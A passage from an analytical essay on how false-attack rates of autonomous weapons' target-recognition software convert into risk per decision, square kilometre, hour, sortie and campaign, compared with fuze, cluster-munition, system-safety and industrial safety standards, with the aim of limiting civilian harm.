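Hardly any of the tests published in 2025 and 2026 report f itself. Some of the highest scores come from MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A modern neural network scores 99.1 percent on it in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). A vision-language model averages about 96 percent in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), which warns that such results may not carry over to new data. The unit in these tests is one small image of one of the ten vehicles. The software never has to reject a non-target, so the score can't be converted into a false-attack rate.

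Shaya also found that much of the score doesn't depend on the vehicle. He blanked out the middle of each image, leaving a thin frame of the surrounding ground, and retrained the network. It still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The network had learned to recognise the background clutter, which is the same in the training and test images.

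Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used real war footage. They cut 289 images of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and had a general-purpose vision model sort them into types such as armoured personnel carriers and military trucks. The table sets the results of these tests beside each other:

| Test | Unit | Familiar or easier conditions | Unfamiliar or harder conditions |
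|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya: 40 civilian vehicle types, radar | Image of one vehicle | 97% correct in the scenes used for training | 23% correct in new scenes |
| Shaya: the same vehicle types, seen from different heights | Image of one vehicle | 83–89% correct at the angle used for training | 26% correct at 45 degrees from it |
| Flynn and colleagues: military vehicles, radar | Image of one vehicle | 92% correct on known targets | 74% correct with unknown vehicles added |
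| Alblas and colleagues: vehicles in Ukraine, video | Cropped image of one vehicle | 88% correct in the best video | 45% correct in the worst |
| Lenhard and colleagues: drones, thermal video | Detection in one frame | 3% of detections false | 76% of detections false |

Accuracy falls most when the scene changes. Shaya's network did better in the new scenes, at 31 percent, when he showed it only the vehicle, so the background was lowering its accuracy. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem either. When he withheld images at the test angle for a few vehicle types but supplied them for the rest, the network identified only 9 percent of the withheld types correctly and mostly mistook them for the other types. This error is worrying in a weapon because a network that has to choose among known types may well choose one that is a target.

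The thermal-video result comes closest to a rate per engagement, since it divides false detections by all detections. Both figures in the table come from the same test footage, with the same share of targets, so the rise from 3 to 76 percent must come from the software. Another comparison by Lenhard and colleagues is harder to interpret. They found that 1 percent of detections were false over water and 11 percent in front of buildings, but the share of drones among the objects in view may also have differed. Some of the false detections in front of buildings were aircraft that the detector mistook for drones.

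Ready-made civilian software does poorly on military footage. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on footage that none of the developers could have used for training, filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The best detector scored 29 percent for average precision, a standard measure that combines finding objects with avoiding false detections. On a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 percent for small objects viewed from the air, as a loitering munition's camera would often show them. Some of the errors that lowered the scores were harmless, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel.

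Average precision is a poor measure of wrongful engagements. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) shows that once a detector has found all the objects it is going to find, further false detections do not lower its score. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", to make the civilian software usable, so even a perfect score on their test would not show that the software could distinguish a tank from a van.

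None of these tests used the software of a fielded weapon, and a manufacturer with plenty of its own footage could do much better. Worse performance in unfamiliar conditions would still matter, because under the conversion formula a small absolute rise in f can greatly increase the wrongful share of engagements when targets are rare. As an illustration, if f were 1 in 10,000 on the test range and 1 in 100 in a new country, while s stayed at 0.9, the wrongful share would rise from about 1 percent to 52 percent with one real target per hundred objects.

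## Per square kilometre, per hour and per sortie

A failure rate per target decision is useful to a planner only if they know how many objects the weapon will examine, which nobody knows before a flight. The planner does know the size of the search area and how long the munition can fly. From the late 1990s, researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school in Ohio, worked out how to calculate a flight's risk from the software's error rate.

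Rosario traces the work to a 1998 paper by Jacques and Robert Leblanc. Analysts at the time rated a munition by its probability of kill, the chance that one shot destroys the target. That number leaves out most of what can go wrong when a munition has to find its own target within tens of square kilometres. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes the LAM, a design of the period that the US Army was considering. It weighed about 100 pounds, and its designers wanted it to cruise for 45 minutes, scan the ground with a laser radar and attack whatever its software recognised as a target.

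The researchers mainly wanted to know how often such a munition would succeed. False attacks mattered to them because a munition that hits a wreck can't then attack a tank. But their formulas work just as well for estimating the risk to civilian vehicles, such as a bus.

### False attacks per square kilometre

Jacques multiplies the object density η, the number of target look-alikes per square kilometre, by the false-attack rate f. This gives the first conversion:

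**false-target attacks per km² = ηf**

If there are two such objects per square kilometre and the weapon attacks 1 percent of them, it makes one false attack for every 50 km² it searches. Jacques points out that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks per square kilometre than one looking for a command van around a highway junction.

The next step is the chance of searching a whole area, A, without any false attack. Cut the area into n small plots. Each has a chance of about ηfA/n of containing a false attack, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − ηfA/n)^n. As the plots get smaller, this approaches

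**chance of no false attack = e^(−ηfA)**

where e is about 2.718. When ηfA is small, the chance of at least one false attack is almost the same as ηfA itself, so for good weapons simple multiplication will do.

Jacques applies this to a munition searching 50 km² that recognises 80 percent of real targets and destroys 80 percent of those it attacks. The table gives the results of his formulas, first with a single target in the area and then with an average of five:

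| False attacks per km² | Chance of searching 50 km² without one | Success with one target | Success with about five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 62% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 13% | 36% |

With one target, success drops quickly above 0.01 false attacks per square kilometre. Jacques reports that in earlier analyses no other factor mattered as much to the success of these munitions, so an army has a selfish reason to reduce false attacks. That reason is weaker when targets are plentiful. With five targets, a tenfold increase in false attacks per square kilometre, from 0.001 to 0.01, lowers success by only eight percentage points.

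Jacques checked his formulas against a simulation of two munitions, and the results differed by at most 5.5 percent. This is good evidence that the algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that real battlefields resemble the simulated one. The simulation scattered false targets at random and independently of each other (a Poisson field), while real tractors and buses gather in villages and along roads.

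The meaning of α varies in these papers. In Jacques's 2002 paper it is the rate of false attacks per square kilometre, ηf. In the 2005 paper by Kish and colleagues it is the density of false targets, η, which must be multiplied by f to give the attack rate. Schulz uses it for the density and then, a few pages later, redefines it as the attack rate. A planner who takes an attack rate of 0.0002 per km² from a paper that follows Jacques, reads it as a density, and multiplies it by an f of 1 in 10,000 will underestimate false attacks by a factor of 10,000.

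### A two-hour flight

A munition searches a strip of ground as wide as its sensor's view, called the swath. The area it covers in an hour is the width of the swath times its speed. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, puts speed, swath and time into the formula in place of the area. That gives the other two units:

**false-target attacks per hour = ηf × swath width × speed**

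**chance of a false-target attack per sortie = 1 − e^(−attacks per hour × hours searched)**

In this example, the better weapon from the last section, with f = 1 in 10,000, flies at 100 km/h with a swath of half a kilometre, so it searches 50 km² per hour. It searches for two hours over farmland that has two non-targets per square kilometre that could be mistaken for a tank.

1. Per square kilometre, the weapon makes 2 × 1/10,000 = 0.0002 false attacks.
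2. Per hour, it makes 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01.
3. In two hours, it would make 0.02 on average, so the chance of a false attack is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2 percent.

Counting the objects examined gives the same answer. In two hours the munition covers 100 km² and examines 200 non-targets, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked, so the expected number of attacks on non-targets is 0.02.

Now send the same munition over a desert that has a hundredth as many non-targets:

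| Unit | Farmland (2 per km²) | Desert (0.02 per km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-target examined | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Square kilometre searched | 1 every 5,000 km² | 1 every 500,000 km² |
| Hour of search | 1 every 100 hours | 1 every 10,000 hours |
| Two-hour sortie | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |

The same software can make a hundred times fewer false attacks per hour over desert than over farmland, because the rate depends on the place as much as on the weapon. A manufacturer that tested over the desert could truthfully advertise 10,000 hours between false attacks, while a buyer in a farming country would see one every 100 hours.

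The 2 percent figure is optimistic compared with the rest of this literature. Jacques's graphs cover rates from 0.001 to 0.1 false attacks per square kilometre, five to 500 times the rate in the farmland example.

The 2 percent also covers all false-target attacks, including those on harmless clutter and decoys. Rosario notes that a false target might just as well be a hospital. If four in 19 false attacks hit protected people or objects, as in the first section's example, the chance of a wrongful engagement in the farmland is about 0.4 percent per sortie, or 1 in 240. The four-in-19 share will differ elsewhere, so a planner who has Jacques's separate false-attack rates for each type of non-target should multiply the rate for civilian vehicles by their density and exclude harmless objects such as haystacks.

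#### What moves the hourly rate

At 200 km/h the munition would search twice the area each hour, so the hourly rate would double to 0.02, while the rate per square kilometre would stay the same. In practice the rate per square kilometre would probably get worse too. Kish and colleagues note that sensor quality depends on altitude, viewing angle and also speed, because a faster munition has less time to look at each object.

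Counting hours in transit as exposure has the opposite effect. If the munition needs an hour to reach the search area, counting all three hours lowers the rate from 0.01 per hour to 0.007.

Averages over several places can also mislead. Suppose that one sortie in ten goes over a town with 19 non-targets per square kilometre and the rest go over open country with 0.1. The average density is still about 2, and the average risk is still just under 2 percent per sortie. But the risk is 17 percent for a sortie over the town and 0.1 percent for one over open country. About 95 percent of the false attacks would happen in the town.

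The rate per sortie also depends on the number of tanks, because a munition that destroys itself in its attack stops searching once it finds one. If the farmland has one tank in every 20 km² and the munition recognises 90 percent of them, the average search ends after 26 minutes. The chance of a false attack then falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent per sortie, although the rate per hour of search is still 0.01. Once the tanks have left, the munitions fly their full two hours and the risk per sortie rises four- or fivefold. An army that recorded only sorties would see this increase but lack the search times needed to explain it.

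### Capping the chance per sortie

Kish and colleagues regard a cap on the chance of a false attack per flight as crucial for making autonomous weapons acceptable to the people who would use them. In their main example there is one target somewhere in the search area, and the munition would pass 25 false targets if it flew the whole route. The planner can choose only the recognition threshold. With their numbers, 1,000 flights would on average end like this:

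| | No cap | False attacks capped at 0.2 per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the target | 535 | 483 |
| Attacks a false target | 318 | 200 |
| Attacks nothing | 147 | 317 |
| Hit rate s | 72% | 56% |
| False-attack rate f | 2.5% | 1.3% |

The uncapped column shows the setting that gives the munition its highest probability of attacking the target, 0.535. At that setting, it attacks a false target with a probability of 0.318. The cap lowers that probability to 0.2, but it also lowers the probability of attacking the target to 0.483. Per 1,000 munitions, the planner gives up 52 attacks on the target to avoid 118 false attacks, and many more munitions run out of fuel without attacking. That trade looks worthwhile. The capped munition is still a terrible weapon by any humanitarian standard, because it makes a false attack on one flight in five, though some of those attacks would hit only clutter.

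The cap limits the product of density, false-attack rate and area searched, so a planner can meet it by lowering any of the three. In the farmland example, a cap of 1 percent per sortie would require better software, with an f of about 1 in 20,000, or a search of one hour instead of two, or a district with half as many tractors. I think this flexibility is an advantage of the unit, because all of these changes protect people.

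The cap also becomes more restrictive automatically where there are more false targets. With 250 false targets along the route instead of 25, the same formulas give the munition a 20 percent chance of hitting its target without the cap and 8 percent with it. Most commanders would send something else if the chance were that low, which is roughly what a limit should achieve in a crowded place.

All this depends on knowing the density of false targets beforehand. According to Kish and colleagues, the planner can get everything needed from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, the list of enemy units and equipment. But an order of battle lists tanks, and the planner needs the number of other things that look like tanks. If the planner sets the threshold for 25 false targets and the route really has 75, the chance of a false attack is 47 percent, not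 20, even though the munition is working exactly as specified.

### One warhead or several

A single-use munition can make at most one wrongful attack per sortie, even if its software is bad and the area is crowded. A drone that drops bombs and flies on can make up to one for each bomb it carries. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) extends the formulas to vehicles with one warhead, several or an unlimited number. *Decision Factors for Cooperative Multiple Warhead UAV Target Classification and Attack* (Decker, 2004) also analyses vehicles with several warheads among many targets and false targets.

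The difference hardly matters when false attacks are rare. Over the farmland, a reusable drone would make an average of 0.02 false attacks per two-hour flight, and the single-use munition has a 2 percent chance of making one. The difference grows as false attacks become more likely. At the uncapped setting in the 2005 example, a drone with unlimited warheads that flew the whole route would average 0.64 false attacks per flight and make two or more on 13 percent of flights. The single-use munition would average 0.32. With ten times as many false targets and the same threshold, the drone would average 6.4 false attacks per flight, while the single-use munition would average fewer than one.

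The chance of a false attack per sortie is an incomplete measure for a reusable weapon, because a flight with six false attacks counts the same as a flight with one. The average number of false attacks per sortie is the better measure.

Reusable weapons do have an advantage at the end of the flight. A single-use munition that hasn't attacked by then is worth nothing to the army, so a poor chance of hitting a tank is better than none. When Kish and colleagues let the threshold vary during the search, with no cap on false attacks, the best strategy was to accept weaker and weaker evidence as time ran out, which they call "go for broke". Under this strategy, the hit rate reaches 100 percent before the flight is over. On their curve the false-attack rate then reaches 100 percent too, so the munition attacks the next object it meets.

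A steady hourly rate would be quite wrong for such a weapon, since much of the danger would come in the last few minutes, and a test that stopped early would miss it. But the army would lose little by forbidding the weapon to attack more readily near the end of its flight, because in this example a varying threshold is never more than 3.4 percent better than the best fixed one. The tactic has no purpose for a drone that can land and fly again, although Rosario points out that a false attack is also a smaller loss for such a drone, because it has other warheads left.

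### Circling over the same ground

Everything so far assumes that the munition flies over each piece of ground once and that nothing on the ground moves. Dunkel, Schulz and Rosario all assume a single sweep, and Dunkel leaves moving targets to later research because they would complicate his simulation too much. These assumptions are reasonable for a munition that searches a large area in parallel strips, but a loitering munition may spend its whole flight above one village.

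Suppose the two-hour munition circles over 10 km² of the farmland. It still sweeps 100 km² in total, but it covers the same ground ten times and finds the same 20 non-targets on each pass. As with repeated video frames, the risk depends on how often errors repeat. It is 2 percent if each pass is independent and 0.2 percent if the software always gives the same answer about the same object. A square kilometre searched is therefore an ambiguous unit for a loitering weapon unless it is clear whether repeat visits count.

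Jacques's example, with three types of non-target and an average f of 10 percent, gives an intermediate estimate. If the munition's errors are independent from one pass to the next for a given type, it would have attacked 57 percent of the non-targets after ten passes, compared with 65 percent if type made no difference and 10 percent if errors always repeated. On these assumptions, repeat passes are nearly as dangerous as passes over new ground. They would be less dangerous if the software misidentified a particular tractor from every angle or from none.

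*Probability Modeling of Multi-Type Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Papadopoulos, 2007) models loitering attack drones at the pessimistic extreme, assuming that they search at random, don't remember what they have examined, and never run out of fuel. Such a drone, with any error rate above zero, would eventually attack a parked tractor unless it hit something else or broke down first.

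Designers can also use the extra passes to confirm a target, as Jacques does with his pairs of munitions. In Dunkel's simulations of groups of eight munitions, confirmation greatly reduced false attacks. But when the original false-attack rate was below about 0.005 per square kilometre, it also reduced the number of targets killed. An army with fairly good software might therefore prefer to skip confirmation, even though confirming targets would protect civilians.

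Traffic changes the calculation more than repeat visits do. Suppose a road crosses the 10 km² and the munition examines 300 new vehicles on it every hour. In two hours it examines 600 vehicles and the 20 objects that were there all along, and the chance of a false attack is about 6 percent, nearly all of it from the road. The object density η doesn't reflect this traffic because it measures only what is in the area at one moment, and a road that looks almost empty in every photograph can still carry thousands of people in a day.

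The hour is a sensible unit over a road like this, with about 0.03 false attacks per hour for as long as the traffic keeps up. The square kilometre is better over a field of parked machinery, because the munition has nothing new to examine after the first pass. Which restriction helps also depends on whether the vehicles are parked or passing through. Shrinking the search area removes parked tractors from the count, but if the road still runs through the smaller area, the munition may examine just as many vehicles. Cutting the flight from two hours to the LAM's 45 minutes would reduce the vehicles examined on the road from 600 to 225.

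## Units used in existing weapon and safety rules

Decades ago, engineers chose different denominators for the failure rates of fuzes, chemical plants and airliners. They usually had good reasons, which anyone writing a limit for autonomous weapons can learn from.

### One item or a whole fleet

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, applies to every kind of US military equipment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also refers to it, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024). Engineers who use the standard can divide the number of mishaps by their choice of exposure: the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. In rules for its Arnold test complex, the Department of the Air Force (2026) calls a hazard probability "without meaning unless it is attached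 to a specific exposure period".

MIL-STD-882E sorts mishaps into probability levels from "frequent" to "improbable" and defines each level twice, once for a single item and once for a fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely but possible in the life of one item. Across a fleet, it is "unlikely" but "can reasonably be expected to occur". In the standard's example figures, remote covers probabilities from just under 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million.

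Suppose a munition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal accident at some point in its life. That chance is remote, and a crew that handles only one will almost certainly never see the accident, but an army that owns 100,000 should expect ten fatal accidents over the munitions' lifetimes.

| Chance over one munition's life | Level | Accidents expected among 1,000 | Accidents expected among 100,000 |
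|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 1 in 1,000 | Remote | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Remote | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | Remote | 0.001 | 0.1 |

For an army with 100,000 munitions, "remote" could mean 100 accidents or a 10 percent chance of one. A footnote adds that the fleet's size "should be defined", but the footnote is in an appendix of optional guidance.

The choice of exposure can also change who has to approve the risk. In the last section's farmland example, a munition on a two-hour flight has about a 1 in 240 chance of a wrongful engagement. Such an attack can kill, which puts it in the standard's worst severity category, "catastrophic". The standard's matrix then combines severity and probability into a risk level:

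| Unit of exposure | Wrongful engagements | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-target examined | 1 in 47,500 | Remote | Serious |
| Square kilometre searched | 1 every 23,750 km² | Remote | Serious |
| Hour of search | 1 every 475 hours | Occasional | High |
| Two-hour sortie | 1 in 240 | Occasional | High |

At the Arnold complex, only the commander can accept a high risk, while the head of a group or division can accept a serious one. Under rules like these, an office could avoid needing the commander's approval by counting objects instead of sorties.

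In practice, the office might not calculate a rate for the software. The standard leaves likelihood out of its initial assessment of software. Engineers grade each software function by how much control it has and how bad the consequences could be, and the grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it.

It is also debatable whether a wrongful engagement counts as a mishap under the standard, because a mishap involves unintentional death or damage and a crew launches a munition intending to destroy something. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1, added civilian harm to the standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the amendments, which include a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to record any requirements for reducing it. The plan behind the amendments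 called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. None of the amendments Hales lists specifies a denominator for a rate of civilian harm.

A full revision, MIL-STD-882F, has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the current text, but a revision would go ahead only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved it. The Arnold rules of May 2026 still cite revision E with Change 1, so MIL-STD-882F had apparently not come out by then.

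### A limit for each phase of a fuze's life

A fuze sets off a munition's explosive. Until it is armed, a barrier or an open switch stops it from doing so. Once it is armed, any firing signal can set off the warhead, including an accidental one. The US fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, limits failures per fuze and separately for each phase. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a presentation by a US Army fuze engineer, gives the same limits and dates the latest revision, F, to 2017:

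| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Fuze fires too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence begins | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is the point at which an explosion no longer seriously endangers the people who launched the munition. Janow's *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* gives the Army's working definition as the distance at which the crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that would have a 50% chance of breaking bare skin.

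The limit on early arming is a thousand times looser in the last phase than in the first, most likely because people are less exposed to the shell. A shell may spend twenty years in depots, ships and trucks with people working around it, then about a hundredth of a second in the barrel next to a gun crew, before flying away from them. An armed fuze also needs a further fault before it explodes, which helps to explain why the limit on early firing stays at one in a million until the shell has left the barrel.

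These limits would look absurd if stated per hour. One early arming per million fuzes over 20 years of storage is one every 175 billion hours of storage, while one per 10,000 fuzes during a hundredth of a second in the barrel is 36 per hour of barrel time. An army can decide how many shells to buy and fire, but it can't usefully limit the time they spend in the barrel, so the fuze is the better unit.

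The one-in-a-million figure comes from a campaign total. Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, traces it to the minutes of a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons laboratory. The participants wanted a reasonably good chance that troops could fire the entire stockpile of an item without a death. They estimated that two independent safety features, each failing no more than once in 2,500, would meet a rate of one in five million.

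With a stockpile of a million fuzes, a failure rate of one in five million gives an 82 percent chance of no failures, while a rate of one in a million gives a 37 percent chance. The familiar one-in-a-million limit is therefore strict for a small stockpile but rather lax for a large one. Gladstone recommends that NATO explain in its guidance where the number came from, and that anyone granting a waiver consider its basis. This is good advice, because an official who knows only the rate can't tell when the stockpile has become too large for it.

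Fuze designers can build very safe devices. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a US Navy report, describes a family of missile safety devices that began in 1957. The Navy had put more than 175,000 of them into service without a safety failure, although that is too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

### One percent of two million

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground until somebody clears them, steps on them or picks them up. In 2008 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, after 2018, US forces use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded.

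One percent sounds strict, but an American M26 rocket carries 644 submunitions. At 1 percent, a rocket would leave six or seven duds on average, and 99.8 percent of rockets would leave at least one. A launcher that fired its full load of 12 would leave about 77. Estimates by Human Rights Watch and the United Nations of the numbers used in past wars give much larger totals:

| War | Submunitions used | Duds at 1 percent |
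|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 (US and British forces) | 1.8 to 2 million | 18,000 to 20,000 |
| Southern Lebanon, 2006 (Israel) | About 4 million | About 40,000 |
| Gulf War, 1991 (coalition air strikes only) | About 20 million | About 200,000 |

Actual failure rates were higher, which made the totals worse. The UN estimated that up to a million submunitions failed in Lebanon, or about a quarter of those fired. They included Israeli M85s, some with a self-destruct device meant to leave hardly any duds. A 2007 study published by Norwegian People's Aid, a group that clears mines, put the failure rate of the self-destructing version in Lebanon at about 10 percent.

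The Pentagon dropped the deadline in November 2017. Commanders could keep using the old stocks, and new munitions could qualify either by meeting the 1 percent limit or by having features that make duds less dangerous. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine older artillery shells with a dud rate that the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35 percent. At that maximum rate, a shell carrying 72 or 88 submunitions would leave about two duds.

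The submunition is a sensible unit for a manufacturer, who controls how reliably each one works. But the danger to a farmer depends on how many duds are in the field, which also depends on how many shells the artillery fired at it. The 1 percent rule did not limit the total number of duds, so an army could comply with it and still leave 20,000 behind.

### Per demand or per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in factories, refineries and machinery, measures failures per demand or per hour. If a plant needs a safety function no more than once a year, as is typical of a valve that shuts off a reactor when the pressure gets too high, engineers state the chance that it fails when needed. If the function works continuously, or the plant needs it more than once a year, they state dangerous failures per hour.

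A stuck shut-off valve does no harm until the pressure rises, so what matters is whether it is stuck on that day. When a machine relies on a safety function all the time, a failure can cause an accident almost at once, and the number of accidents grows with the hours of operation. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and the fourth is the strictest:

| Level | Seldom needed: failures per demand | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
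|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year.

For a loitering weapon, the safety function is to avoid attacking non-targets, and each non-target that comes into view is a demand. The munition over farmland meets 100 of them an hour, so engineers would have to use the hourly column. If f is 1 in 10,000, the munition would reach level 3 in the per-demand column, on the border of level 4. But it makes 0.01 false-target attacks per hour, which is 1,000 times the limit for level 1. Even counting only wrongful engagements, the hourly rate is about 200 times that limit.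 The munition would also miss level 1 over desert, where it meets one non-target an hour.

One weapon can have some functions that are rarely needed and others that are needed often. A Patriot battery that guards a city may go a year without needing to shoot down a missile, so a failure rate per demand suits that task. But the battery must also hold fire whenever a friendly aircraft passes, perhaps hundreds of times a day. A manufacturer's failure rate per demand for the first task gives the buyer no information about the second.

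Civil aviation measures failure rates per flight hour. American and European guidance requires that each failure condition that could destroy an airliner occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators also derived this limit from a total. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 such failure conditions and divided the allowance among them.

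Some of these failures matter only at one moment, such as landing. Engineers calculate their probability for an average flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. The same landing fault therefore looks ten times rarer per hour on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, even though each flight has one landing.

### Choosing the unit for target selection

These cases suggest choosing a measure of exposure that the hazard depends on and that somebody can control, such as the number of fuzes an army buys or the hours an airline flies. The hazard from an autonomous weapon grows with the number of non-targets it examines, but a commander directly controls only the number of weapons, the hours and the search area.

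Other parts of the analogy fail more seriously. The fuze limits stop applying at safe separation, or once friendly forces no longer need protection, when a loitering munition is only beginning its search. Fowler notes that the fuze standard normally doesn't cover the part that detects the target. The rules also grew out of concern for the weapon's own users. *The Navy's Plans for Design Safety of Fuzes* (Corbin, 1967) defined "unsafety" as the probability of experiencing the destructive force of one's own weapon before its intended launch and safe separation, which doesn't cover harm to a family in a car 40 kilometres away.

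Fuze designers use two safety features that respond to different physical conditions, so that a single accident is unlikely to defeat both. According to Redington, engineers can assume that the software in such a system fails every time, provided that a reliable barrier still prevents an explosion. A loitering munition usually has no such barrier behind its recognition software. If the software mistakes a bus for a tank, the munition can destroy the bus even when all the fuze's safety features work correctly.

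A human supervisor could serve as the barrier, but the Arnold rules put human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An analyst who relies on a person as a major safeguard therefore can't rate the mishap as remote, let alone improbable.

A fuze's surroundings are easier to specify than a battlefield. Engineers can test a fuze by dropping it, shaking it, heating it and spraying it with salt. Even so, Corbin cautioned that no single set of conditions applies to the fuze safety figure and that measuring it might not be practical. Janow stresses that the Army certifies a fuze for one configuration and one application, and that approval doesn't carry over to another. For target-recognition software, even moving to the next valley can count as a new application. Unlike a fuze in a depot, the software also faces an enemy who can change the conditions on purpose, for example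 by parking tanks among civilian trucks.

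## From a small rate to a campaign total

The one-in-a-million limit for fuzes began with the question of whether troops could fire the whole stockpile without a death. A government can ask the same question about using an autonomous weapon throughout a campaign. The answer depends on the false-attack rate f and on N, the number of non-targets the weapon will examine.

Suppose an air force flies 2,000 two-hour sorties with reusable armed drones that find and attack vehicles on their own. The drones examine 100 non-targets an hour, the same rate as the munition over farmland, so in 4,000 hours they examine 400,000. They keep searching after an attack, so finding a tank doesn't reduce that number. For simplicity, assume again that every non-target is protected, which makes every false-target attack a wrongful engagement. If only four in 19 of these attacks hit someone or something protected,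 the expected totals below would be about a fifth as large.

### How many, and whether any

The average total is a simple product, which Jacques also uses to count false attacks in his model:

**expected wrongful engagements = N × f**

This tells a planner how many wrongful engagements the campaign will probably bring. Whether it could pass without any is a different question. The weapon spares one non-target with probability 1 − f, two with probability (1 − f)², and all of them with probability (1 − f)^N, provided that its errors are independent, which they are not when many weapons share a fault. So:

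**chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^N, or very nearly 1 − e^(−Nf)**

For the 400,000 non-targets, the two formulas give:

| False-attack rate f | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04 | 4% |

The last column is useless for comparing weapons that are all almost certain to cause at least one wrongful engagement. Reducing f from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would prevent 360 wrongful engagements but barely change the chance of at least one. That chance matters when a single incident could do great damage, for example by breaking up a coalition or ending peace talks.

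In the bottom row the two figures are almost equal, as they were for a single flight, but a little further up they differ and are easy to confuse. An expected total of 0.4 means that about 67 of 100 such campaigns would have no wrongful engagement, 27 would have one and six would have two or more. A weapon with an f of 1 in 400,000 would average one wrongful engagement per campaign, but the chance of at least one would be 63 percent.

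Biologists who run many statistical tests on the same data have the same problem. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* calls the expected number of false positives the per-family error rate, and the chance of at least one the family-wise error rate. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the per-family error rate is 0.5 and the family-wise error rate is about 40 percent.

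Few people can work out cumulative risk in their heads. According to *Narrative visualizations*, earlier research suggests that people on average underestimate small risks that build up over repeated exposure, though the average may combine many who badly underestimate them with others who slightly overestimate them. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* argues that people probably can't estimate cumulative risk accurately without help, especially under stress and a heavy workload. In its experiment, computed estimates of the cumulative risk helped novices navigate through storms in a simulated flight. A commander is in much the same position as those novices, so a staff officer who reports "1 in 10,000" should also report "about 40".

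The actual number of errors in a campaign can differ from the expected total, even when that total is correct. If the expected total is 40 and errors are independent, the actual number would fall between about 28 and 53 in 19 campaigns out of 20.

### Forty wrongful engagements in every unit

At an f of 1 in 10,000, the drones make 40 wrongful engagements. Say that they also make 1,600 correct ones. The campaign then looks like this:

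| Unit of exposure | Amount | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Target decision on a non-target | 400,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engagement | 1,640 | 2.4% (1 in 41) |
| Sortie | 2,000 | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Hour of search | 4,000 | 1% (1 every 100 hours) |
| Square kilometre searched | 200,000 | 1 every 5,000 km² |

Also counting the decisions about real targets would hardly change the first row. With a hit rate of 80 percent, the drones examined 2,000 real targets, which adds half a percent to the number of decisions.

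Multiplying a rate by the exposure from another row gives a meaningless total. Applying the 2.4 percent rate to 400,000 decisions would predict 9,600 wrongful engagements, while applying the 1 in 10,000 rate to the 1,640 engagements would predict practically none. The second mistake is more likely because an army knows how many attacks it carried out but often has no record of what its weapons assessed but did not attack.

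In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites reports of a 10 percent error rate for Lavender, a program that listed 37,000 people as potential targets for Israeli officers. If the 10 percent refers to people on the list, it means about 3,700 mistakes, however many people the program assessed.

### When the campaign moves

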